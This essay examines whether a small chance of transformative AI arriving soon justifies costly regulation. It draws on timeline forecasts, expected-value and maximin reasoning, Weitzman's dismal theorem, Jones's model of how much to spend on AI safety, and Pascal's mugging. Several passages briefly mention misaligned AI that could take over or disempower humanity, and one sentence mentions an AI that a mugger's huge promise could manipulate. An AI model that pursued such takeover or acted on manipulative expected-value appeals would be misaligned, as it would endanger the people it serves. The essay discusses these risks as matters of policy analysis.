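# Does a Small Chance of Early Advanced AI Justify Too Much Regulation?

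## What is the early-arrival argument for regulating AI now?

The early-arrival argument is that even a modest probability of transformative AI within a few years is reason enough to regulate AI now. Transformative AI means AI powerful enough to change civilisation as much as the industrial revolution did. People who make the argument need only believe that nobody can rule out such AI arriving soon, and that a government which waits for proof will have no time left to prepare.

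The rival premature-regulation argument is that rules should wait because transformative AI is probably distant, or too poorly understood for anyone to regulate sensibly. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a well-known version of this argument to the Financial Times in 2023. According to PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn*, LeCun called the debate on existential risk "very premature until we have a design for a system" that could match a cat at learning. Gizmodo, covering the same interview, reported that he also drew a comparison with regulating jet airlines before anyone had invented them. The comparison illustrates both reasons for waiting, since in 1900 jets were decades away and a legislator who worried about them anyway would not have known to write rules about cabin pressure.

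The debate over when advanced AI might arrive is about a decade old, and estimates have shortened considerably. Helen Toner (2025), in *'Long' timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, recalled that before ChatGPT, having "short timelines" meant seeing a real chance of extremely advanced AI within 10 or 20 years. In 2016, one writer published an 8,500-word post defending a chance of more than 10% by 2036. Opponents saw no sign that such systems would arrive in the next 30 years and wanted attention on bias, surveillance and poor labour conditions instead. By 2025, many of the sceptics were also talking about 10 or 20 years. This shift may be limited to the technology world. A reader of Toner's essay replied that a room of computational physicists, asked whether AI might soon replace them, had laughed and answered "not in our lifetimes".

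The US Congress returned from recess in September 2026 to urgent warnings about AI but had little agreement on whether or how to intervene, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). Some who now urge regulatory restraint no longer argue that advanced AI is far off. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) accepts that some safety restrictions are necessary, but calls for narrow ones aimed at specific, measurable risks instead of broad ones aimed at hypothetical risks.

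### Arrival dates as a probability distribution

Advanced AI can have some chance of arriving soon even if it is probably far off. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written on existential risk, argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) that nobody should settle on a single arrival date. He says forecasters should spread their probability over all the years in which transformative AI might appear, leaving some for the far future. The median is the year by which half of that probability has accumulated. An 80% interval leaves out the earliest tenth and the latest tenth of the probability.

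Ord's median date for the arrival of advanced AI is 2038. By this he means AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned (if it pursued goals its makers did not intend) and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, with about a 1 in 5 chance of arrival within five years. Counting from 2026, that means roughly 10% by 2029, 20% by 2031, 50% by 2038 and 90% by about 2126. The early tail of this forecast is the roughly 20% chance of arrival before 2031.

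The range is wide because well-informed people disagree by decades, and adopting a narrow one means treating most of them as almost certainly wrong. Many of them are also unsure individually. Ord points to 2023 forecasts by the researchers Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil of when AI will be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. The three are known for very different medians, but their curves have the same lopsided shape and overlap a good deal.

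Ord recommends that governments hedge by putting more effort into preparing for early AI dates than their probability alone would warrant, because the world is least prepared for them. Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. Because the experts also find it credible that the volcano will stay quiet, the mayor carries on as though it will. Ord thinks ministers are prone to the same mistake with AI, feeling free to assume their preferred date because the evidence does not rule it out. The other common mistake is to wait for the uncertainty to clear. It will probably not clear until the events are under way, and by then only hurried and blunt measures will remain.

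Advocates of early rules less often quote the rest of Ord's forecast, which puts a four-fifths chance on advanced AI being more than five years away. By then the leading companies, core technologies and geopolitical order may all be different. Ord's example is the American export controls on advanced chips, which may have backfired by 2035 by giving China a reason to build its own chip industry and 13 years to get good at it. A broad distribution is a reason to prepare for early arrival, but also to be wary of preparations that make sense only if AI arrives early.

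### The argument in steps

Put into premises, the early-arrival argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody can confidently exclude transformative AI within the next few years.
2. If it comes that soon, it could do grave and perhaps irreversible harm.
3. Protective measures take years to build, so a government that starts once the evidence is conclusive starts too late.
4. A government ought not to neglect a credible risk of that gravity while it can still reduce it.
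5. Therefore the government should regulate now.

Advocates differ over the probability in the first premise and over what they conclude. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell makes the most modest version of the argument in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (2026). Chappell writes that reasonable uncertainty should leave at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years, and that even 1% is a credible near-term risk because nobody can be confident that humanity would long survive the development. The paper concludes that this risk calls for urgent further investigation and precautionary measures, though a footnote leaves open what form the measures should take. It is meant for people who think the subject is not worth discussing at all.

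Even so, a commenter called fergusq disputed the 1%, replying to Chappell that the chance in any given decade is far lower because today's language models lack abilities that general intelligence requires, so progress on them is no evidence that it is near. Ada Lovelace's contemporaries had good reason to be excited by Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, fergusq noted, but the first general-purpose electronic computer came a century later. Chappell answered that Lovelace could have thought it 99% likely that progress would soon hit a hurdle and still have left 1% for the alternative. A decade with startling progress, in which a fair number of experts take superintelligence seriously, is also not an average decade. Chappell's reply seems right about the number, since putting the chance well under 1% requires great confidence that the current technology is irrelevant. The reply is weaker against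 fergusq's other objection, a version of LeCun's point about jets, that a legislature with no idea what the dangerous technology will look like has little to regulate short of banning AI research altogether.

Some campaigners for a global pause in AI development would set their deadline by the date when the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) reaches 10%, rather than by the median date. AGI is roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. On Ord's curve, this would move the deadline from 2038, the median, to 2029. By then, the campaigners want a treaty that bans superintelligent AI, which is a far greater demand than Chappell's.

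Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a third version of the argument in *We're Not Ready* (2023). He saw a serious risk, above 10%, of transformative AI "within a few years", and thought adequate protection in that time was unrealistic. Information security alone could take years to build up, and nobody can schedule breakthroughs in alignment, the science of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. If everyone shared these views, he would choose a worldwide pause backed by regulation, but he was far less sure about pursuing a pause in the world as it is. He thought it would be bad to have a pause that rested on executive orders, with patchy enforcement and a good chance of reversal by the next president. He instead supported responsible scaling policies, in which companies commit in advance to stop if their models become more dangerous than their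 safeguards can handle, with stricter regulation to follow. He disclosed as a conflict of interest that he is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the companies that would write such policies.

In 2016, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. Seven years later, the same figure was given for the chance within "a few years". A commenter who quoted the 2016 estimate in the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* complained that writers worried about AI tend to publish low-sounding numbers. "At least 10%" is indeed a minimum, though it is easy to read as a best guess.

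None of these writers derives a particular law from a probability. Chappell starts from a 1% chance and concludes in favor of research and precaution, while someone who starts from 10% could support either a treaty or voluntary commitments. To reach the fifth step, an advocate must also show that a given rule would reduce the danger by enough to outweigh its drawbacks, which can't be inferred from the arrival date.

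### Current forecasts

Forecasters disagree about the chance that advanced AI arrives early, partly because they are forecasting different things. Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts AI that can match or beat the best human specialists at almost every kind of mental work. As Ord reported it in March 2026, his distribution had 2028 as the most likely year, but only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord converts this into a 28% chance of arrival during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later. Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work.

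Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from 2027 in January 2025 to the end of 2029 that August, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. In 2026 the group's forecasts moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) concerned an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Kokotajlo's median for that moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. Forecasts changed little in August, when *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added methods based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. Brendan Halstead gave the Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, after lowering the model's figures to allow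 for factors it might have missed.

Forecasts then moved sharply earlier. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the current acceleration due to AI itself. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such an AI-driven speed-up by November. They wrote the update quickly and could not say with confidence why the model had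 missed the speed-up.

Since August, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it, so the dates they give are conditional. This matters little for deciding whether to regulate, because a government making that decision needs to know what would happen if it did not intervene.

A much larger panel expects AGI much later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts). It uses a strict definition of AGI: a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times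 the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. If that happens, the median expert put a 25% chance on it happening by 2039 and 50% by 2050, while the superforecasters' median date was 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050, though combining medians from separate questions gives only a rough estimate.

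The same survey shows how much the forecast depends on the definition. On average, the experts gave a 24% chance that AI's effect on society by 2040 would be on the scale of agriculture, and another 11% chance that it would be on the scale of the rise of humans. They therefore considered a civilisational change by 2040 more likely than a system that passes the AGI test by about the same date. The AGI date alone would mislead a legislator who wants to know when AI will transform society.

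Lifland and colleagues now expect advanced AI to arrive early, so their call for an immediate pause or a marked slowing of frontier development doesn't depend on an argument about unlikely outcomes. The early-arrival argument matters most to people with long timelines, such as an official who finds 2050 plausible, agrees with the median expert on the panel, and concludes that nothing need be done this decade. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that most forecasters underestimated the last 18 months of progress, which gives such an official another reason for doubt.

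### Arrival and catastrophe

All the figures so far concern when AI arrives. How likely it is to cause a catastrophe is a separate matter, and both sides often slide from one to the other. The two probabilities multiply:

P(catastrophe from early AI) = P(early arrival) × P(catastrophe, given early arrival)

Karnofsky puts the chance of transformative AI within a few years above 10%. He separately estimates a 10% to 90% chance of a world run by misaligned AI, or something similarly bad, if AI that powerful arrives relatively soon and on something like the present course. If the first figure is exactly 10%, the combined chance is 1% to 9%. Chappell's 1% also refers to arrival, so if the chance of catastrophe after arrival is 10%, the combined chance is 0.1%.

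Many campaigners for a pause believe that superintelligence, once built, would almost certainly kill everyone, so for them a 10% chance of arrival is close to a 10% chance of extinction. A critic who accepts their forecast of arrival but sees only a 5% chance of extinction if it happens would put the overall risk at half a percent. The two may argue for a long time about forecasts when they actually disagree about how dangerous superintelligence would be. Ord's volcano analogy also blurs the distinction between arrival and disaster, because an eruption beside a town is itself a disaster, whereas the arrival of transformative AI might go well. Among the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 57.5% expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be somewhat or very positive.

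The two factors are also not independent. Karnofsky's range applies to AI that comes soon, and Ord argues for hedging because the world would be least prepared then. The same system might be safer in 2045, after two more decades of work on security and alignment. But some dangers do not depend on an early date. Chappell includes the gradual disempowerment of humanity, which could also follow from slow progress. The first factor alone can justify some policies. If AI might take over most office work within five years, a government that wants to be ready for mass unemployment has reason to prepare, whatever it thinks about extinction.

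Critics of the early-arrival argument make three main objections. The first is that it is a Pascal's mugging, where a tiny chance of an enormous payoff seems to require an absurd sacrifice, and that such reasoning would justify almost any rule. The second is that early rules protect the largest AI companies, either because small firms find compliance harder to afford or because large ones come to shape the rules in their own interest. The third is that nobody can estimate the chance of early arrival reliably enough to justify a costly policy.

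## How does a small probability come to justify a costly rule?

A small probability of disaster can justify a costly rule if the disaster is bad enough. Economists make the comparison with expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For a rule meant to prevent a catastrophe from early AI, the expected benefit is:

Benefit = P(early arrival) × P(catastrophe, given early arrival) × share of that risk the rule removes × loss

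The rule is worth having if its benefit exceeds its cost. The share of the risk the rule removes depends on what it makes people do.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5% chance of transformative AI within a few years and a 10% chance that it then causes a catastrophe. The chance of such a catastrophe is 0.5%. A rule that removes 5% of that risk lowers the chance by 0.025 percentage points, or 1 in 4,000. This reduction is the rule's marginal probability.

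If the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output, the rule is worth $25 billion. That is enough to justify making companies report on their most capable models, but not a long halt to AI development. A halt that cost $1 trillion would cost more than it was worth even if it removed the danger completely, because avoiding a 0.5% chance of losing $100 trillion is worth only $500 billion.

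If the catastrophe instead kills all 8 billion people, the lives lost are worth $40,000 trillion at $5 million each, and the same rule is worth $10 trillion.

| Assumed loss | Benefit of a rule that removes 5% of the risk | Share of the risk a $1 billion rule must remove to pay for itself | Share a $1 trillion halt must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 trillion | $25 billion | 0.2% | Impossible (200%) |
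| $40,000 trillion | $10 trillion | 0.0005% | 0.5% |

The charge that the early-arrival argument justifies too much depends on the bottom row, where almost any rule passes even though both rows use the same forecast of AI's arrival. A $1 billion rule needs to remove only one part in 200,000 of the danger. Nobody could measure an effect that small, so supporters can claim it without being proved wrong. Opponents can just as easily claim that the rule increases the danger by the same amount, which would make it a terrible idea. When the loss is this large, the result depends on whether the rule works at all.

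Some defenders accept the large numbers and think governments should act on them. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes, without any appeal to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. They think democratic governments should not use one prominent longtermist argument, because it implies reducing the risk of extinction even if that requires extreme sacrifices from people alive today. The worked example supports their first point, since it counts only people now living. But it also shows that leaving out future generations is not enough to prevent the calculation from justifying very expensive rules.

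### Maximin: planning for the worst case

The formula needs probabilities, and many people doubt that anyone can estimate them for a technology that does not yet exist. Farber (2022) writes in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* that cost-benefit analysis works well when analysts can quantify the chance of harm with reasonable confidence. They often cannot do so for an unprecedented event such as runaway AI, and ignoring the event could badly skew the result. Economists call such unquantifiable uncertainty Knightian, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921.

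Maximin is a decision rule that works without probabilities by choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) illustrates it with an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A will either pay you $100 or get you shot. Option B will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, you should choose B.

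The philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice, thought it was suitable only when nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the chooser cares very little for gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and the alternatives include outcomes the chooser could hardly accept. Gardiner built a version of the precautionary principle on these conditions and added that the threat must be realistic.

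The condition about gains is plainly hard to meet in the case of AI. Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, points out that eliminating AI's worst-case scenarios would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. To show how badly maximin can go wrong when gains matter, he imagines a technology that might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or might lose $10 million. Under maximin, a government should ban it. He also imagines a society facing a long list of hazards, each with a catastrophic worst case and an unknown probability. The society could spend so much on eliminating one of them that it had nothing left for an extremely bad hazard with a 90% chance of happening.

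The rule's record in practice is also discouraging. Gardiner thought it fitted genetically modified crops, and the political theorist Jon Elster thought it fitted nuclear power. Sunstein says both examples now look badly out of date.

A regulator can often do without maximin, because knowing the range of outcomes is enough. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, it should go ahead whatever the odds within that range. This method, called breakeven analysis, fails when the possible harms run from nothing to human extinction and the possible benefits from nothing to trillions of dollars. AI looks roughly like that to someone who declines to give any probabilities.

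Sunstein concludes that maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are not hugely different, and following maximin does not mean giving up a great deal. But he also thinks strong protective measures are reasonable against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability if waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he includes AI among his examples. If we take too many precautions, he writes, "well, so be it," which is oddly relaxed given that he spends several pages on the downsides of precautions.

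In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) has fewer reservations. Computer scientists had argued in *AI Snake Oil* that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson, a law professor, replied that this principle would invalidate many existing laws, and that governments had acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without precise probabilities. For AI he recommended maximin, under which adopting a rule that reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe is better than waiting until the rule's costs and benefits are easier to quantify. He called SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of frontier AI models, "a small step in the right direction".

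Maximin does not support SB 1047. If extinction is possible without the bill, it is still possible with it, though perhaps less likely, and maximin ignores likelihood. Both options have the same worst outcome, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either. It would favour only a policy that made extinction by AI impossible, which means something close to a complete and permanent ban, and only if the ban's worst case were not equally bad. Tokson describes a reduction in the probability of disaster, which is an expected-value argument.

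Tokson also thinks experts can roughly estimate the chance of extinction by multiplying the chances of its components, such as the development of superhuman AI and a failure to align it, using precedents from chess programs to extinctions caused by invasive species. If they can, Rawls's condition that probabilities be unavailable does not hold. Tokson also allows that regulation would be unjustified if policymakers judged that the benefits of the innovation it impeded outweighed the harms. This is ordinary cost-benefit analysis with rough numbers. His claim that governments may act on rough numbers is persuasive, and it does not need maximin.

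### The dismal theorem

Expected value can lead to conclusions almost as drastic as those of maximin. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, proved what he named the "dismal theorem", under which the expected loss from certain catastrophes has no upper limit. Weitzman, a Harvard economist, was writing about global warming, but his reasoning applies to any danger on which there is little data and no firm limit to the damage. It goes like this:

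1. An extra dollar matters more to people the poorer they are. In the formula economists commonly use, the value of one more unit of consumption (its marginal utility) is C^−η, where C is consumption and η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, halving consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable. As consumption approaches zero, the value rises towards infinity.
2. Nobody knows how widely the possible outcomes are spread. People have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations.
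3. The true spread may be wider than the estimate. Allowing for this gives the probability distribution a fat tail, meaning that the probability of an outcome still falls as the outcome gets more extreme, but more slowly than exponentially.
4. Far enough into the tail, marginal utility therefore rises faster than probability falls.
5. Adding up the whole tail gives an infinite expected marginal utility. Taken literally, society should give up nearly everything it has to make the danger slightly smaller.

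The fat tail in step 3 can make extreme outcomes far more probable while hardly changing the probability of ordinary ones. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, compares two distributions for the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. Both give a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C. For at least 10°C, the thin-tailed distribution gives a chance of less than one in a million, while the fat-tailed one gives 1.4%, about 20,000 times as high. Evidence about moderate warming could hardly show which distribution is right.

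William Nordhaus, an economist who built one of the best-known models of climate policy, objected to step 1. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagines that a killer asteroid might hit the Earth and that deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's formula, society should pay however small the probability of impact, even if it were 10 to the power of minus one million. This looks much like Pascal's mugging. Nordhaus thinks real societies would tolerate a tiny chance of annihilation if preventing it were ruinously expensive, so the value of avoiding it must be finite.

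*Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2010), by Robert Pindyck of MIT, examines what happens when marginal utility is limited. It uses a deliberately simple model in which warming of 10°C destroys 91% of consumption, and compares a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution, each with about a 10% chance of warming above 4.5°C. With no limit, expected marginal utility is 13 times the no-warming level under the thin-tailed distribution and infinite under the fat-tailed one. If marginal utility stops rising at 10°C, the fat-tailed figure is also about 13 times the no-warming level. If the limit is set lower, the thin-tailed distribution gives the stronger case for cutting emissions.

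Weitzman had anticipated this reply. His own model includes a minimum level of consumption, which he ties to the value society places on its survival, and he accepts that such a limit makes the infinite result finite. He objects that the result then depends on a limit nobody knows how to set. Pindyck's formula supports him. If marginal utility stops rising only when 99% of consumption is gone, the fat-tailed figure is about 63, and at 99.9% it is about 298, while the thin-tailed figure stays at 13. So although Pindyck is right that infinity is a poor guide to policy, adding a limit does not make the answer reliable.

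For AI, the $40,000 trillion in the worked example is a limit of this kind. With that limit, removing a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction is worth only $40,000, so negligible probabilities no longer dominate everything else. But removing a 0.5% chance is still worth $200 trillion, so bounding the loss does little to restrain anyone who thinks the chance is that high.

Nordhaus also tested whether real disasters have tails as fat as the theorem requires. Using falls in output across 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, he found that an infinite result would require η to be at least about 4, which is higher than economists normally observe. These data tell us little about AI because they include no disaster that killed a country's entire population.

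His most useful point for regulation is that the dismal theorem concerns only the size of the expected loss, while a government needs to know how much of that loss a particular measure would prevent. If no policy could stop the worst asteroids, their infinite expected loss would be irrelevant to deciding what to do. Likewise, the expected loss from the worst AI outcomes is irrelevant to deciding whether to adopt a rule that leaves them exactly as likely as before.

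A large expected loss is also a poor guide to how much a society can afford to spend. Pindyck supposes that there are twelve possible catastrophes, each of which people would pay 10% of GDP to avoid if it were the only one. Avoiding them all would cost 120% of GDP, so they must pay less for each. An AI rule that seems worth its cost when considered alone has to compete for money with defences against pandemics and nuclear terrorism. Pindyck and Nordhaus still took extreme risks seriously. Pindyck wrote that people facing a near-existential and "not totally improbable" threat that they can reduce should do something about it. Nordhaus, in 2010, included "robotic enslavement" among the possibilities that justify careful attention to tails.

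### How much to spend on AI safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones builds a model that puts a finite price on extinction and accounts for how well the remedy works. He starts from the $10 million that American agencies commonly use as the value of a life, which makes avoiding a 1% chance of death worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. He compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he does not claim that 4% was the right amount.

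In the model, a typical person divides income y between consumption c and spending x on reducing the risk, so as to maximise:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u(c) is the benefit of consuming now, and δ(x) is the chance of extinction, which falls as safety spending x rises. V is the value of the person's future life if humanity survives, and β discounts it because it comes later. Spending more on safety means giving up consumption now for a better chance of enjoying V.

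Jones's baseline is a 1% chance of extinction, faced once, after ten years. Half of that risk is beyond the reach of any spending. A full year's GDP would remove half of the rest. He gives no weight to future generations. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. The amount changes considerably when he alters one assumption at a time:

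| Change from the baseline | Best annual spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Extinction risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Extinction risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| Some weight for future generations | 29.5% |

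Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random, including extinction risks from 0% to 2%. On average, the best level of spending was 8.1% of GDP, and in 65% of the simulations it was at least 1%. One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school. Jones told Gilson he could not name an exact figure but that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

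In a third of the simulations, however, the best amount to spend was zero, even though everyone's life was at stake. Jones gives a rough test for when this happens. It multiplies three numbers: the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years available, and what people would pay to be rid of all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. If the result is below 1, no spending is worthwhile. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending is only a fifth as effective, the result is 0.6, and the best policy is to spend nothing.

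The combined risk reached earlier from Chappell's 1% was a 0.1% chance of extinction, and with that figure the result is 0.3. On Jones's assumptions, the most modest version of the early-arrival argument may therefore justify no spending at all, while the 0.5% risk in the worked example justifies spending 8.3% of GDP. The cut-off is sharp partly because, on his curve, the first dollar is not much more effective than later ones. If a few cheap measures would remove much of the danger, they would be worth buying even at a 0.1% risk.

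Jones's 1% baseline is cautious compared with a survey he cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers, in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Tokson's statement that a majority of experts put it at 10% or more may therefore depend on the wording. Jones's weakest input is the effectiveness of spending. He lets the share of removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate range from 0% to 99%, in effect admitting that nobody knows. It is also hard to see how safety researchers could quickly put 15.8% of American GDP, nearly $5 trillion a year, to good use.

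These results do not by themselves justify a pause, because they concern spending on safety rather than restricting development. Jones assumes that AI will be developed and asks how much to spend on making it safer. In the model, a dollar spent on safety reduces consumption by a dollar but does not slow income growth. A pause would also forgo whatever AI would have contributed in the meantime, including any lives it would have saved, and the model does not include this loss.

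Jones examined that trade-off in an earlier paper, from 2024, on an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. He found, to his surprise, that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a summary and extension of that work for non-economists, shows that the case for accepting high risks weakens if the economy can also grow without advanced AI. The two papers are compatible, because someone who expects AI to cure diseases has reason both to want it built and to pay heavily to make it safe.

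The 8.1% average therefore supports safety research, better security and more testing much more directly than it supports a ban. Jones suggests funding safety research with a tax on GPUs, the chips used to train AI models. This would also make development more expensive, and any progress lost as a result would have to be counted as a drawback of the tax.

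## Is acting on a small chance of early AI a case of Pascal's mugging?

Critics who call the early-arrival argument a Pascal's mugging can point out that when everyone's life is at stake, a rule can be worth its cost while achieving very little. On the earlier figures, a $1 billion rule pays for itself if it lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 40 million.

### The thought experiment

Eliezer Yudkowsky, now one of the best-known people warning that AI could kill everyone, introduced the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to create and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if you refuse.

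The mugger's number has four arrows, which are a notation for very large numbers. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 27. With two arrows, 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. With three, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) made of about 7.6 trillion threes.

Yudkowsky argues that as a threat gets bigger, our belief in it need not fall fast enough to cancel out the increase. The usual mathematical version of Occam's razor halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit in its shortest description, but a very short description can specify a very large number.

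For example, say a stranger promises you 10^10 happy days and you put the chance of delivery at 1 in 10^16. The offer's expected value is a millionth of a day. The stranger then adds a zero to the exponent, raising the promise to 10^100 days. If you deduct eight bits for the extra character, your probability falls by a factor of 256, while the payoff grows by a factor of 10^90. The offer is now worth about 4 × 10^81 days.

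The obvious defence against Pascal's mugging is to distrust a promise more the larger it is. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) is a dialogue in which the mugger gets round this defence. He has forgotten his gun, so he asks Pascal to hand over his wallet now in return for many times its value tomorrow. Pascal replies that the larger the sum, the less likely he is to see it. The mugger then claims to have magic powers and asks how likely it is that he has them and will keep any promise he makes, however extravagant. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days for the wallet, which holds 10 livres, worth one happy day to Pascal. The expected gain is 100 days for the loss of one, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

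Bostrom's mugger stresses that his powers are finite. This distinguishes the case from Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness is worth more than anything on Earth. Rejecting infinite values is therefore enough to answer Pascal's wager but not the mugger's argument.

Yudkowsky did not think anyone should pay the mugger, but he worried that an AI built to follow the standard formula would, and he had no satisfactory way to stop it. A reader objected that the mugger might just as easily kill people because you had paid, so the two possibilities cancel. Another replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. The cancellation has to be exact, because with numbers this large the slightest remaining difference outweighs everything else.

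### How critics apply it to AI

Bram Cohen, the programmer who created BitTorrent, tells a version of the story in which a stranded alien needs $20 to repair a spaceship and promises to return with enough wealth to bring about utopia. If everyone on a planet fell for this, the economy would collapse as their money went to con artists. Cohen would tell the alien that he would gladly help a real one, but that paying a fake would leave him with less to give if a real one turned up, so he would like to see some evidence.

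Cohen thinks people who warn of an AI apocalypse have produced no evidence for their beliefs that AI will inevitably bring disaster and that all work on AI brings it closer. He calls both claims "rank speculation" and thinks the opposite guesses are just as plausible: AI might bring utopia, so we should hurry, or safety-minded research might postpone the disaster by centuries. When Cohen wrote, the people he criticized had not fully called for a ban on AI research, and he was complaining about money for safety institutes that he thought had achieved nothing. Some campaigners now want a treaty against superintelligence, which is a much larger demand than the mugger's $20.

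In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare Pascal's wager to the argument that, if extinction is unfathomably bad because it prevents every life that might ever be lived, preventing it should always be everyone's top priority. They think this argument strongly influences the AI safety community. They also point out that the conclusions are drastic even without counting future generations. A 1% chance of losing billions of lives would be enough to make governments consider stopping AI development, so the basis for the 1% estimate matters a great deal.

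Safety rules are usually based on records of past events. An insurer pricing a driver's risk of an accident has data on similar drivers. Even for asteroids, scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to large ones that nobody has seen. Narayanan and Kapoor find no comparable record for extinction by AI. Estimates of that risk multiply guesses about when AI will arrive, whether it will be misaligned, and whether anyone could stop it. On this view, an aviation regulator who acts on a risk of one in a million has a stronger justification than a legislature that acts on a 5% risk from AI.

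The objection is strongest when it concerns a general policy, as it does in the example of Cohen's planet. A legislature that will act on any claim of extinction risk will hear many such claims. Someone can always describe how a particle accelerator or a radio signal to another star might cause human extinction, and nobody can prove that the chance is zero. If large stakes make up for any amount of doubt, the legislature has no grounds for rejecting any of these claims.

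### Is 1% a tiny probability?

Defenders of AI safety work often reply that the probabilities in dispute are far higher than the mugger's. Societies routinely guard against risks much less likely than these, and people consider it prudent. The figures below are rough.

| Risk | Probability |
|---|---|
| An engine fails during an airline flight | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| An engine failure causes a fatal crash, per flight | Less than 1 in a million |
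| A building collapses, per year | 1 in a million or lower |
| A planet-killing asteroid strikes, per century | 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million |
| Early AI causes a catastrophe, if arrival has a 1% chance and catastrophe then has a 10% chance | 1 in 1,000 |

People don't consider it Pascal's mugging to prepare for an airliner's engine failing, even though most pilots will never face it. Manufacturers design airliners to keep flying if an engine stops, and pilots rehearse the failure in simulators and review what they would do before each take-off.

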